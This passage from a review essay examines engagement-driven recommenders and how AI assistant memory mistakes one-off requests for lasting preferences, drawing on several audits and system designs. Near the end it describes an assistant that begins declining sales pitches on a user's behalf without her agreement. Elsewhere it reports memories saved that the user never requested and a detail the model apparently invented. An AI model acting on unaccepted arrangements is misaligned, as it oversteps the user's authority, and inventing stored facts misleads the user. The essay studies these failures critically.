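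An impulsive click is more like Evans and colleagues' doughnut than the commuter's old road, because the user is responding to the item in front of them. Impulse and habit can also combine, as when someone opens the app out of habit and then stays on impulse.

### A deliberate self and an impulsive self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may love crisps, or may hope the host will take the bowl away.

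Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two selves. The deliberate self, system 2, decides whether to open the feed. The impulsive self, system 1, then reacts first to each item. With probability *p*, which they call the content's moreishness, the item appeals to system 1 and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, system 2 chooses whether to stay.

The deliberate self gets an average value of *v* from each item while its interest lasts. After each item, its interest continues with probability *q*. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each of them is worth *v* − *W*. In the second, the deliberate self has had enough, but the user stays for as long as the impulsive self keeps going. That adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each at a loss of *W*. If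 *S* is what the user gains from a session and *T* is its length, then

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the expected gain is negative, the deliberate self doesn't open the feed at all.

Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 2, and a platform tries out two changes to its feed.

| Feed | *p* | *q* | Items per session | Gain to the user |
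|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.875 | 9 | 7 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from six items to nine, but one reduces the user's gain by three quarters and the other nearly doubles it. A platform can't distinguish them by session length alone.

If the platform keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions grow to ten items, at which point *p* is 5/6 and the user gains nothing. Any further increase makes her stop visiting, and the platform would see one of its keenest users suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the longest sessions always occur where the user gains nothing.

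Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose *q* stays at 0.8 and *v* rises with moreishness, as 2 + 0.8*p*. The user's gain then rises from 5 at *p* = 0 to 6 at *p* = 0.5, and falls to 4.2 at *p* = 0.8. Sessions get longer throughout, so engagement is a good guide to the user's gain only up to *p* = 0.5.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that aims to make its users happy. It fails because its model of them treats everything they do as what they want. The paper's own model also simplifies by assuming that users correctly predict what a visit will be worth and open the feed only after weighing it up. The second assumption seems doubtful because people sometimes pick up their phones without thinking.

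### What brings people back

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, suggest learning from when people return to a platform instead of what they do while they are there. A session that was worth the time should keep bringing somebody back for a while, whereas the pull of a merely moreish one should soon fade. They write the rate at which a user visits at time *t* as

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t'<t}\Big[\alpha^1_{t'}\,\beta^1 e^{-\beta^1 (t-t')} + \alpha^2_{t'}\,\beta^2 e^{-\beta^2 (t-t')}\Big]$$

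Here μ is the user's baseline rate, and the sum covers every past visit *t′*. α¹ and α² are how many further visits the session at *t′* triggers through impulse and through value, and β¹ and β² are how fast those effects fade. The method depends on the assumption that impulse fades faster (β¹ > β²).

Suppose time is measured in days, and β¹ is 4 and β² is 1, as in most of the researchers' simulations. A moreish session triggers 0.4 visits through impulse and 0.1 through value, while a useful session triggers 0.1 through impulse and 0.4 through value.

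| Time since the session | Extra visits per day after a moreish session | Extra visits per day after a useful session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each session triggers half a visit in total, so the sessions can be distinguished by the timing of return visits but not by their number. The system compares the content of many sessions with the visits that followed to estimate separately what draws the user in and what she values, and can then base its recommendations only on what she values.

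Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two if the effects fade at different rates, the sessions cover a wide enough range of content, and what the platform shows does not depend on when the user returned in the past. Real feeds probably violate the last condition, since they adapt after every visit.

The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data generated from their own model. When the two effects faded at the same rate, the estimates of what the user valued were very poor, but they improved sharply as the rates moved apart. Recommending by estimated value gave the simulated user the highest value possible. A recommender that served both impulse and value, as a stand-in for engagement, gave her little more than half that value once the two conflicted even slightly. The test of fading rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from one simulated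 user. Somebody who opened an app twenty times a day would need 140 years to produce as much data, though the researchers suggest that a platform could pool the records of similar users.

Habit is a deeper problem for this method. A man who has opened the same app at breakfast for years may keep doing so long after it stopped being worth his time. Because the habit lasts, the model would count it as value. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour, and cite evidence that value and long-term retention tend to go together. That may be true of most users, but it doesn't help the system recognise those who return out of habit.

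Another approach compares what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, assume that people think more about value when they rate something than when they pick it. Suppose value makes up 25% of a person's choice and 75% of their rating, and temptation makes up the rest. A documentary has a value of 8 and a temptation of 2, while a reality show has a value of 3 and a temptation of 9. The person picks the reality show, which scores 7.5 to the documentary's 3.5, but would rate the documentary higher, by 6.5 to 4.5. Given those percentages, a system could calculate an item's value and temptation from both scores.

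People may not choose the most valuable item a feed recommends. One of the researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. Their recommender therefore considers each item's value, how likely the person is to pick it, and what they would do otherwise. It beat the alternatives in simulations, including some based on real film ratings. But the ratings data didn't record what people had been offered, so the researchers simulated the choices. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings and that a rating reflects what the person thought of the film, though some people rate things for other reasons.

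### Likes meant for the algorithm

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people change their behaviour to influence what a system will recommend later. Somebody who reacts only to the song playing should behave the same way whatever they believe about the algorithm, so the researchers varied what participants believed about it and chose the songs at random.

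The researchers recruited 750 people online and analysed the 657 who remained after excluding technical failures, inattentive participants and extreme outliers. Each person used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions, and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The researchers told half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their taste and recommend music to them at the end. They told the rest that the study was about what music people in general like.

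Before the second session, the researchers divided participants again. One group heard that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another heard that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. A third group heard nothing new. The table shows the average effects.

| What participants heard | Likes and dislikes | Time spent on each song |
|---|---|---|
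| Likes matter more (compared with nothing new) | 2.9 more | No clear change |
| Listening time matters more (compared with nothing new) | 3.0 fewer | No clear change |
| They would get recommendations (compared with a study of general taste) | 3.6 more | Shorter |

The group who heard about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, and the group who heard about listening time rated 6.4. The second group's listening times varied slightly more, as would happen if people lingered on songs they wanted more of and hurried past the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

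People who expected recommendations also skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. Their average listening time was lower by 0.2 on a log scale, or about 18% if the logarithm is natural. They seem to have hurried through the songs to give the algorithm more to learn from, and to have enjoyed the music less as a result.

Some participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. This is a real concern for the groups told what the algorithm would weigh, since telling people that likes matter more comes close to asking for likes. It is less of a concern for those who expected recommendations, because nobody had suggested that they click more. But if people were acting strategically, the information about the algorithm should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that it did, which they call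 surprising. The experiment shows clearly that likes depend on more than the song, but it is less clear how much of the difference came from planning.

A survey afterwards asked whether people ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47% described doing so, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough, since ChatGPT classified the answers in ten sessions and the 47% has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

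One participant said they were not keen on the band Blink-182 but clicked "like" on one of its songs in the hope of getting more rock. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they didn't want a feed full of similar ones. Some used private browsing or kept several accounts so that a link from a friend would not affect their recommendations.

### Reading a signalling like

A recommender that treats the listener's like on the Blink-182 song only as a sign of interest will wrongly infer that she enjoyed the song, and it may then offer more Blink-182 when she wanted other rock bands. It will also wrongly infer that people who hold back dislike songs they enjoy.

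But a like that somebody gives on purpose can be better evidence of what they want next. Suppose a woman enjoys half the songs she hears. She wants more songs like 70% of the ones she enjoys, and like 30% of the ones she doesn't. If she likes songs as a plain reaction, she gives a thumbs-up to 60% of those she enjoys and 10% of the others. If she likes them as a signal, she gives one to 90% of the songs she wants more of and 5% of the others. After one thumbs-up, Bayes' rule gives these results:

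| How the system reads the thumbs-up | Belief that she enjoyed the song | Belief that she wants more like it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reaction | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Signal | 0.68 | 0.95 |

For a recommender, the second column of beliefs matters more. People who make deliberate demonstrations for a learner are informative for the same reason.

To use a thumbs-up as a signal, the system needs to estimate what the user believes it does. A missing thumbs-up is weak evidence if the user thinks only listening time counts. The system also has to infer what "more like it" refers to, such as the band, the genre or the mood.

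Signalling also makes it harder to compare two algorithms. Cen and colleagues point out that a new algorithm may get more likes because people enjoy its recommendations less and are clicking more to push it towards better ones.

### When the deliberate self can steer

A person who wants to train a feed may also struggle to resist it. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when such a person can still train the feed successfully. In this model, the deliberate self decides whether to start on an item, the impulsive self decides how long to continue, and the algorithm is designed to maximize viewing time.

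Suppose a student can watch lectures or celebrity gossip on a feed whose algorithm maximizes watch time. She watches a lecture for ten minutes and gossip for thirty, but a lecture is worth 10 to her and gossip only 8. If she always accepts what the algorithm offers, it will offer gossip. If she still accepts every lecture but accepts gossip less than a third of the time, gossip will average less than ten minutes per offer, so the algorithm will do better by offering lectures.

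Her success also depends on other users. If enough of them are like her, the algorithm expects them to refuse gossip and offers lectures from the start. If most people prefer gossip, it starts with gossip, and she has to refuse some to show that she is different. Say each future recommendation counts γ times as much to her as the one before. Accepting gossip for ever is worth 8/(1 − γ). Refusing once and getting lectures from then on is worth 10γ/(1 − γ), which is more only if γ is above 0.8. With *r<sub>b</sub>* for the value of the better content and *r<sub>a</sub>* for that of the tempting content, the general condition is

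$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

The left side is her horizon, or roughly how many recommendations ahead she plans, and here it must be more than 5. To steer the algorithm, she has to refuse the gossip and give up its value of 8. If her horizon is shorter than 5, she accepts the gossip every time and the algorithm never learns that she would rather have lectures. If gossip were worth 9 to her, she would need a horizon of more than 10. She needs the longest horizon when the tempting content is nearly as good as what she prefers, although she then has less to gain from steering.

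A small button for showing disinterest can help, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. The student can press it to show what she wants while still watching some of the gossip, instead of having to refuse it all. If pressing costs her *c*, and *k* is the time that the better content holds her divided by the time that the tempting content does, the horizon she needs falls to

$$\frac{r_b - (k\,r_a - c)}{r_b - r_a}$$

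When *k* is 1/3 and *c* is 0.5, it falls from 5 to about 3.9. If gossip held her only slightly longer than a lecture, making *k* 0.9, it would fall to about 1.7.

These results are purely theoretical. Shirali assumes that the algorithm has learned how each type of user behaves, and that users know what everything is worth to them. The model also has the deliberate self decide before each run of viewing begins, which a person may not manage when the next video starts automatically. The button helps only if the platform acts on it.

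### Whether "Not Interested" works

Many platforms have such a button, but the evidence that they act on it is mixed. According to Mozilla's *Meager and Inadequate*, YouTube's controls in 2022 had a measurable effect on later recommendations, but it was too small to prevent unwanted videos. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* reports that the audit used data from 22,722 volunteers.

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested TikTok with automated accounts, running the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. In each run, an account watched videos on the topic until the app had learned the interest. The researchers then copied its viewing history into new accounts to compare responses from the same starting point. Some accounts skipped every video, and others marked videos on the topic as "Not Interested". Both responses reduced the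 number of videos on the topic. According to Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026), the button worked better than skipping in three of five runs each for cooking and fitness, and in four of five for sports betting.

The test may have understated the button's effect, because the accounts that pressed it had first watched the video, which TikTok may count as interest. The accounts that skipped a video watched it for two seconds at most. Someone who pressed the button straight away might get a better result.

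In the last stage, some accounts stopped signalling disinterest, and many of them soon had feeds full of the topic again. This happened more often with cooking and fitness than with sports betting. One of the researchers, Piotr Sapiezynski, argues that a button that does not work as described breaks European Union law. But these accounts had also gone back to watching videos on the topic. A person who did that might have changed their mind, and would then want the app to respond. Or they might have given in to an impulse they had pressed the button to escape.

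A system that adds up the evidence without considering impulse will favor what people watch on impulse over what they ask for. Suppose someone who wants less of a topic is 50 times as likely to press the button asking for less as someone who wants more, and someone who wants more is 1.5 times as likely to view each item in full. If the views count as independent evidence, ten of them outweigh the press, because 1.5<sup>10</sup> is about 58. A system that allowed for people watching things they have asked not to see might lower the 1.5 to 1.05. Ten views would then give a combined ratio of only about 1.6, too small to override the request.

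It is less clear how many people use these buttons, and tests with automated accounts can't measure that. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people rarely use such controls because they are hard to use or don't work well. TikTok's button is inside the share menu or appears after a long press on the video. The fact that someone hasn't pressed a button therefore doesn't show that they are happy with a topic. In Cen and colleagues' survey, people who wanted to steer their feeds described using likes, skips and spare accounts.

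Platforms have begun to let users type what they want to see. Meta's social network Threads introduced "Dear Algo" in February 2026, according to Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution*. A user publishes a post asking to see more or less of something, and the feed adjusts. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* reports that YouTube is testing a similar prompt. A typed request can name a topic, which a thumbs-up can't. But a "Dear Algo" post is public, so a user who asks for more about climate science may partly be telling their followers what sort of person they are. Threads added a private version, "Your Algo", in June.

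Even a private, honest request may leave it unclear how long it should apply. Shirali describes a person who wants calm music while working but is a fan of a singer whose songs are too distracting. They should ask for less of that singer during the working day, but in the evening they may want to hear nothing else.

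## Assistants that save a task request as a preference

A reporter once asked ChatGPT for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and it has remembered ever since that the reporter doesn't care for lentils, according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (July 2025). The article's wording suggests that this was true, but the request alone didn't show it. People also leave lentils out because they ate lentils all last week or because a guest can't digest them.

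"No lentils" could have been a task condition, which applies only to one request, or a sign of a standing preference, which a person holds across tasks and over time. Suppose that 10% of people dislike lentils and exclude them from half of the meal plans they request, while everyone else excludes them from 5% of theirs. After one request without lentils, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.53 that the person dislikes them. A second, independent request without lentils would raise it to 0.92, but a second request on behalf of the same guest would barely raise it. The saved memory "User doesn't like lentils" would be the same in all three cases.

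### From a remark to a memory

ChatGPT's older memory system keeps a list of short sentences about the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces how these sentences get onto the list. When the model identifies something in a message as useful for later, it writes a sentence, usually in the third person, and sends it to a tool called "bio", which stores it. ChatGPT can then use the sentence in other conversations.

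Each stage can lose information. The model may extract a detail without the remark that explained it. When it rewrites the detail, it can turn a request into a statement about a person. One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the user could have been making a playlist for somebody else's party. The tool then stores the sentence apart from the conversation that would have helped to interpret it. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, a saved memory remains even if the user deletes the chat it came from.

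### Who asks for memories

Dash and colleagues studied 2,050 memories from 65 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had donated their ChatGPT histories. They searched the message that triggered each memory for explicit requests, using terms such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". They found a request in 84 messages (4%), so ChatGPT saved the other 96% of memories without a request that the search could detect.

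Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same thing in 7,051 memories from 766 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. They searched for commands in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and found none behind 95.36% of the memories.

A keyword search is a rough test that could miss "from now on, keep it short" and wrongly count a question about a grocery store. But such errors would have to be very large to change the conclusion, and the two audits agree closely despite covering very different users.

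*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used 1,079 memories that users had labelled by whether they should be stored. The users wanted to keep 779 of them, or 72%. People often want an assistant to remember things they didn't ask it to remember, so the earlier figures don't mean that people objected to 95% of their memories. A rule of saving only on request would avoid most errors, but it would also lose a great deal that people value.

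Dash and colleagues also checked whether the memories were faithful to what users had said. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 77% of them as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. The researchers conclude that most of the memories are faithful. This is only mildly reassuring about task conditions, because a memory can repeat a user's words exactly and still be too general. For example, "User wants meals without lentils" would score very well. The check also counted earlier memories as part of the user's history, so one mistaken memory could be treated as evidence for the next.

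About half of the memories (52%) described the user's state of mind, and 73% of those, or roughly 38% of all memories, recorded a desire, a category that included preferences and goals. Dash and colleagues treat desires as durable compared with emotions, and take the number of desires as a sign that ChatGPT favours lasting information. But they sorted memories by type and did not check how long any desire lasted, so wanting a cheap dinner tonight would also count as a desire.

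Zaman and Hoque give examples of the opposite problem, where ChatGPT saved passing complaints as if they were lasting traits. One memory, with details altered for privacy, recorded that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough" and an evening fever. The user presumably hoped both would clear up within a week or two. The examples show that this happens, but not how often.

### How ChatGPT's memory has changed

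Most users no longer see this list by default. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes three stages. The company launched saved memories in April 2024. In April 2025 it added a background process, called dreaming, that draws on past chats. In June 2026 it began rolling out a system built mainly on that process, which keeps rewriting a broader summary of the user.

OpenAI says that the original saved memories relied on "strong cues", and its example is an instruction to remember a trip. If that is right, the audits suggest that the cue was hardly ever an instruction to remember.

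The new system has one clear advantage for the lentil problem: it considers many conversations together, so it could detect whether a person leaves lentils out every time or did so only once. It also updates memories as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". But unlike a trip, a request for a meal plan usually has no date, so the system can't work out from the calendar when to stop avoiding lentils.

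OpenAI says it wants memory to carry useful context forward, follow preferences, and stay current. Its tests reward the model for recalling facts correctly and for applying preferences such as vegetarianism. OpenAI's description doesn't include a test that gives the model a one-off request and rewards it for not following that request a month later, although the tests for staying current come close.

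According to the help page, users can read the summary, correct it, or select "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to something less often without deleting the source. They can also see some of the sources behind a reply. OpenAI warns that neither the summary nor the list of sources is complete. Users can switch back to the old list, and temporary chats don't create memories.

Outsiders may now find it harder to check what ChatGPT remembers. Zaman and Hoque report that, to the best of their knowledge, the file that users can download no longer includes individual memories. Both audits used that file, so they describe a system that many people no longer use, and researchers can't simply repeat them on the new one.

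### Four ways to misread a request

Requests can lead to false memories in several ways, and a system needs different evidence to catch each one.

| What the user was doing | The request | The mistaken memory |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a condition for one occasion | Oat milk in this delivery | Prefers oat milk |
| Acting for somebody else | A restaurant for a vegetarian colleague | Is a strict vegetarian |
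| Fitting a particular situation | A desk for a temporary workspace | Likes pale wood |
| Working on a text | A translation of a letter about moving to Lyon | Is moving to Lyon |

People rarely add "but only this time" to a request. As Grice's maxims would predict, someone ordering groceries says only what is needed to get today's order right. Leaving out a time limit is therefore very weak evidence that they meant the request to apply to later orders. An assistant that generalises from the omission is applying a rule that no cooperative speaker has in mind.

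In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for a good restaurant for a farewell dinner and mentions that a co-worker doesn't eat meat. The assistant saves that the *user* is a strict vegetarian. Three weeks later, the user wants a steakhouse for their own birthday, and the assistant filters out the beef. The first conversation included the information needed to avoid this mistake, but the assistant left it out of what it saved.

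Researchers who study these systems can also build the same assumption into their methods. Zaman and Hoque told the model that classified their conversations to treat any symptom as the user's own unless the user explicitly said otherwise. This may be a sensible precaution in a privacy audit, but a memory system that followed the same rule would record that a mother has asthma if she asked about her son's inhaler without saying it was his.

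The desk is a harder case because the buyer chose it for themselves. Tonni and Shahid (2026), in *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You*, use it as an example of a purchase that should guide some recommendations and not others. A buyer who wants a matching shelf will be glad that the assistant remembers the desk, but one who is furnishing a new home may not be, because the desk had to fit a room they are about to leave. If only one desk fitted, its colour is no evidence of taste, and inferring taste from it would be the same mistake as concluding that a wheelchair user keeps to the pavement because grass is forbidden.

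When people ask for help with a text, it may be about an author, a client or an invented character. One user in the study by Dash and colleagues asked ChatGPT to give someone a more interesting occupation than travel writer. ChatGPT then saved to memory that this person had become a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The researchers removed the name, but the person seems to be a character in a story. ChatGPT apparently came up with the new job itself, which is another way false memories can arise.

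Researchers who need reliable preferences sometimes exclude conversations that are mostly task requests. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) extracted preferences from real chats to test how memory affects the variety of an assistant's answers. They excluded chats that consisted mainly of rewriting, translating, polishing, proofreading or summarising, because these usually express temporary requirements. They also excluded role-play, because a description of a character is easily mistaken for a description of the user. A second model, from a different family than the one that extracted the preferences, then checked each preference against the conversation and rejected any that misstated the facts or claimed a wider scope than the user's words supported.

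An assistant could adopt the same rules and save nothing from a translation. It would avoid most errors like the Lyon one, but it would also miss the preference of a user who corrects every draft to British spelling. Tan and colleagues could accept that loss because they needed only 1,000 good examples out of roughly two million conversations, whereas an assistant has only one user's conversations to learn from.

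### Tea for oneself or for a sister

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to keep the missing information attached to the memory. It stores each memory as a record with four parts: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the scope in which it applies, and a status that shows whether it is still active. For example, an order for oat milk can be stored with the scope "this delivery only". If the user later changes their mind or asks the assistant to forget something, the status changes but the record remains.

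To test whether assistants preserve such distinctions, Lu and colleagues wrote pairs of conversations that differ in a single turn. In one pair, the user first says they have got into jasmine tea lately. In the first version, they add that they bought some more yesterday and loved it. In the second, they add that they bought it as a birthday present for their sister, who loves it. The user then asks what to pick up for themselves at the weekend. According to the answer key, the assistant should suggest jasmine tea in the first version and something completely new in the second.

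Across ten pairs on different topics, two language models using these records always chose the expected answer when the user had bought the item for themselves. When the item was a gift, one model chose the expected answer in 0 of the 10 pairs and the other in 1.

This apparent total failure to separate gifts from preferences depends on a debatable answer key. The user had opened by saying they were keen on jasmine tea, and buying some for their sister doesn't contradict that. In Bayesian terms, the gift shouldn't change the system's estimate of how much the user likes it, so jasmine tea remains a sensible suggestion. Lu and colleagues themselves call the key strict. They read the ten gift memories and found that all ten correctly recorded the item as a birthday present for the user's sister. A fairer test would leave out the opening remark, so that the gift was the only mention of tea.

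Their other tests are more informative. Some conversations contained a preference that applied only around certain people, and the user then asked about an occasion they would spend alone. The first model answered correctly in all 10 cases with the full records and in 7 with plain sentences. But the second model answered only 2 of the 10 correctly even with the full records, so a well-labelled memory works only if the model applies the label.

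The labels also made a fairly small difference in a larger test of 5,000 questions about users' preferences. With the first model, the system answered 53.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 52.4% for a version trained without the evidence, scope and status fields. The best rival memory system scored 48.9%, so most of the improvement came from other changes, mainly training the system to write memories with the current request in view. Giving the model the entire conversation history worked better, at 56.9%, but it had to read about 60 times as much text.

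The training data may be part of the reason. When Lu and colleagues inserted a known preference into a training example, they gave it the scope "always". Other records in the same examples could have narrower scopes, but the inserted preferences were the ones the system most needed to get right, and they trained it to treat preferences as applying everywhere.

### Learning by watching

An assistant that can see a person's screen doesn't have to wait for a request. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh et al., 2025) describes a system that uses screenshots and other records of what someone does to write statements about them, each with a level of confidence. From messages to a friend, for example, it might infer that the user is preparing for a wedding. It revises these statements as it receives more records. Eighteen people judged the statements the system had inferred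 from their emails and found about three quarters of them accurate. The system was also reasonably well calibrated, meaning its confidence was a good guide to how often it was right.

The lentil memory lacked a calibrated level of confidence. An assistant could save "may dislike lentils" with a confidence of 0.53 and wait for more evidence before acting on it. But an overall accuracy of three quarters combines results for very different kinds of statements. "The user is comparing hotels in Lisbon" is much easier to get right than "the user prefers small hotels", and only the preference would help or harm the user next year.

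Watching also changes which mistakes are likely. The system may see the vegetarian colleague's invitation and the steakhouse booking on the same afternoon, which would clear up the confusion. But someone buying tea for their sister has no reason to say who it's for, so the system may take it as their own preference.

*Behavior Latticing* (2026) looks for the motives behind what people do by connecting observations from different times and activities and finding what could explain them together. Suppose a student keeps asking a chatbot to do their homework. A system that records the behaviour may offer to do the next assignment. If the student also signs up for extra classes and saves articles on how to study, a better explanation may be that they want to learn the subject but have taken on too much. They might then prefer help with their timetable.

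This is closer to value inference than a list of past requests is, but it goes further beyond the evidence. As with the commuter who ignores the shortcut, several motives can fit the same behaviour, and the most interesting explanation isn't necessarily the right one. Inferring a wrong motive could also do more damage than recording a wrong fact, because the system would use the motive to interpret everything else.

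### Keeping the task apart from the profile

A simple safeguard is to store task conditions separately from lasting preferences. *Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant with two stores. One holds past tasks, including their conditions and results, and the other holds a profile of lasting facts and preferences about the user. Nothing enters the profile unless a separate decision model is at least 80% confident that the user has openly said something lasting about themselves or has told the assistant to remember it.

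In a recorded session, a user planning a game night usually spends forty dollars on snacks but wants to spend sixty that evening. The assistant changes that evening's snack plan to sixty dollars and saves forty as the usual budget. In a later session, it still gives forty as the usual budget. This is a rather easy case for the design because words like "usually" and "tonight" practically label the two amounts, whereas the request for a meal plan without lentils contained no such word.

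Under Wang and colleagues' rule, that request should stay with the meal plan, because the reporter stated no lasting fact. The task store would still hold the request, so if the reporter asked for no lentils in five more plans, an assistant could look back over the tasks and ask whether to save it as a lasting preference. Many people never state the preferences they show most consistently, and on its own the rule as described would miss these because it requires an explicit statement.

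The gate is also quick, with a median decision time of 0.32 seconds. Unlike more elaborate checks, it is practical to run on every remark.

### Trying a memory out before saving it

Zhang and colleagues' system, ConMem, evaluates a possible memory by how it would affect future answers. It generates three requests: one where the memory should help, one where it shouldn't matter, and one where a change of person, time or setting could make it harmful. If the memory is that the user is a strict vegetarian, the requests might be for a plan for the week's dinners, help with a spreadsheet, and a steakhouse for the user's birthday.

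A language model answers each request with and without the memory. One judge, which sees the original conversation but not the memory, picks the better answer. Another decides whether the memory caused the difference. The system then gives each request a score *c* and averages the three:

$$\text{CMTE} = \frac{c_{\text{relevant}} + c_{\text{irrelevant}} + c_{\text{risky}}}{3}$$

The counterfactual memory treatment effect (CMTE) is a memory's average score across three requests. A helpful change to the relevant request scores 1 and a harmful one scores −1, while harm in the risky request scores −1.5. If the false memory removes the meat from the week's dinners, leaves the spreadsheet unchanged and spoils the birthday, its CMTE is (−1 + 0 − 1.5)/3, or about −0.83, and the system discards it. For somebody who really is vegetarian, the memory might score 1, 0 and 0, averaging 0.33, and the system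 keeps it. If the scores cancel out, another judge decides.

Zhang and colleagues compared the system's decisions with users' own on the 1,079 labelled memories. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wanted memories a system keeps and the share of unwanted ones it rejects. Zhang and colleagues adapted MemoryBank, an older method, to score memories by features such as relevance and importance.

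| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Wanted memories kept | Unwanted memories rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save everything | 72.2% | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |
| ConMem | 75.16% | 64.15% | 88.96% | 39.33% |
| MemoryBank | 67.19% | 67.95% | 66.24% | 69.67% |

ConMem's accuracy of 75.16% is only three points better than saving everything, because users wanted most of the memories. It still saved 182 of the 300 unwanted ones. MemoryBank saved only 91 of those, but it discarded 263 wanted memories, compared with ConMem's 86. MemoryBank is better if saving a bad memory does more than about twice as much harm as losing a good one. That seems unlikely when the memories are about taste in music, but plausible when a bad memory records a medical condition the user doesn't have.

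ConMem was also weakest on some of the errors that matter most here. It caught 5 of 15 memories that confused the user with somebody else, 21 of 55 that inferred too much, and 4 of 31 that applied information in the wrong context. It did much better with memories that were simply false or out of date, probably because the system must first come up with a future request that would expose the problem. A false statement is easy to contradict. But if a memory says the user is vegetarian when the vegetarian was a colleague, the system has to identify that possible mix-up before it will test the memory with a request about a steakhouse.

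Replacing Qwen3.8-Max with a stronger language model, GPT-5.6-sol, raised balanced accuracy from 64.15% to 70.93%. But each decision takes at least 14 model calls, which is a lot of computation for a single remark.

Real users supplied the labels, but Zhang and colleagues had a language model write a plausible conversation for each memory, because the original dataset didn't include any. They told the model whether the user had wanted to keep the memory and why, instructed it not to reveal this, and checked the results. Even so, conversations written to fit an explanation may contain clearer clues than real ones.

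### Rules that users set themselves

Another option is to let users decide how the assistant uses what it remembers, since they know whether they were shopping for a sister. In the editor that Tonni and Shahid examine, the user sets a rule for each remembered event. The rule determines whether the assistant may mention the event, and whether it may use the event for recommendations in the same task only, in any task or not at all. A one-off choice therefore has six possible rules. If the user stated an explicit preference, they also choose whether the assistant may treat it as lasting, which makes twelve.

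The editor then shows a preview with one use that the rule allows and one that it blocks. For the desk, the preview might show that the assistant will use the purchase to suggest a matching shelf, but will not conclude that the buyer generally likes pale wood. Every rule in the editor blocks that conclusion, so the preview looks the same whether or not the desk will influence recommendations for the buyer's new home.

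Tonni and Shahid worked through all the possible previews for a rule that limits the desk to its original task. Of 39 pairs, 36 included a blocked example that ruled nothing out, and no pair was enough to identify the rule. Three well-chosen examples would be enough if they showed whether the assistant may mention the desk, whether it may use the desk for the workspace, and whether it may use the desk for anything else.

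In a pilot, 20 people chose a rule for the desk, saw one of the uninformative previews, and predicted how the rule would treat a lamp for the workspace and a bookcase for a new apartment. Ten got at least one prediction wrong or were unsure. None of those ten said the outcomes matched what they wanted, while nine of the other ten did.

The participants were friends and classmates of the researchers, half of them finished in 41 seconds or less, and none saw a better preview for comparison. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that previews mislead people, and it doesn't show whether better ones would help. The editor's replies also came from fixed templates, and a language model might not follow the rules as strictly.

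The counting argument doesn't depend on the pilot, though, and applies to any assistant that asks users to confirm a memory. Asking the reporter whether next month's meal plan should also leave out lentils would show what the assistant had learned from the request, which a promise not to call them a fussy eater would not.

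## Suggestions the user never accepted

An assistant helps a woman deal with a cold sales pitch and adds that from now on it will decline such pitches without consulting her. She replies by asking about something else. Weeks later, the assistant declines another pitch, even though she never agreed to the arrangement. She may be pleased, or she may have wanted to hear from that supplier.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to introduce a different kind of memory error. When ChatGPT remembered that a reporter disliked lentils, it was at least generalising from something the reporter had asked for. Here the assistant made the suggestion, and the user only changed the subject.

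### What it takes to agree

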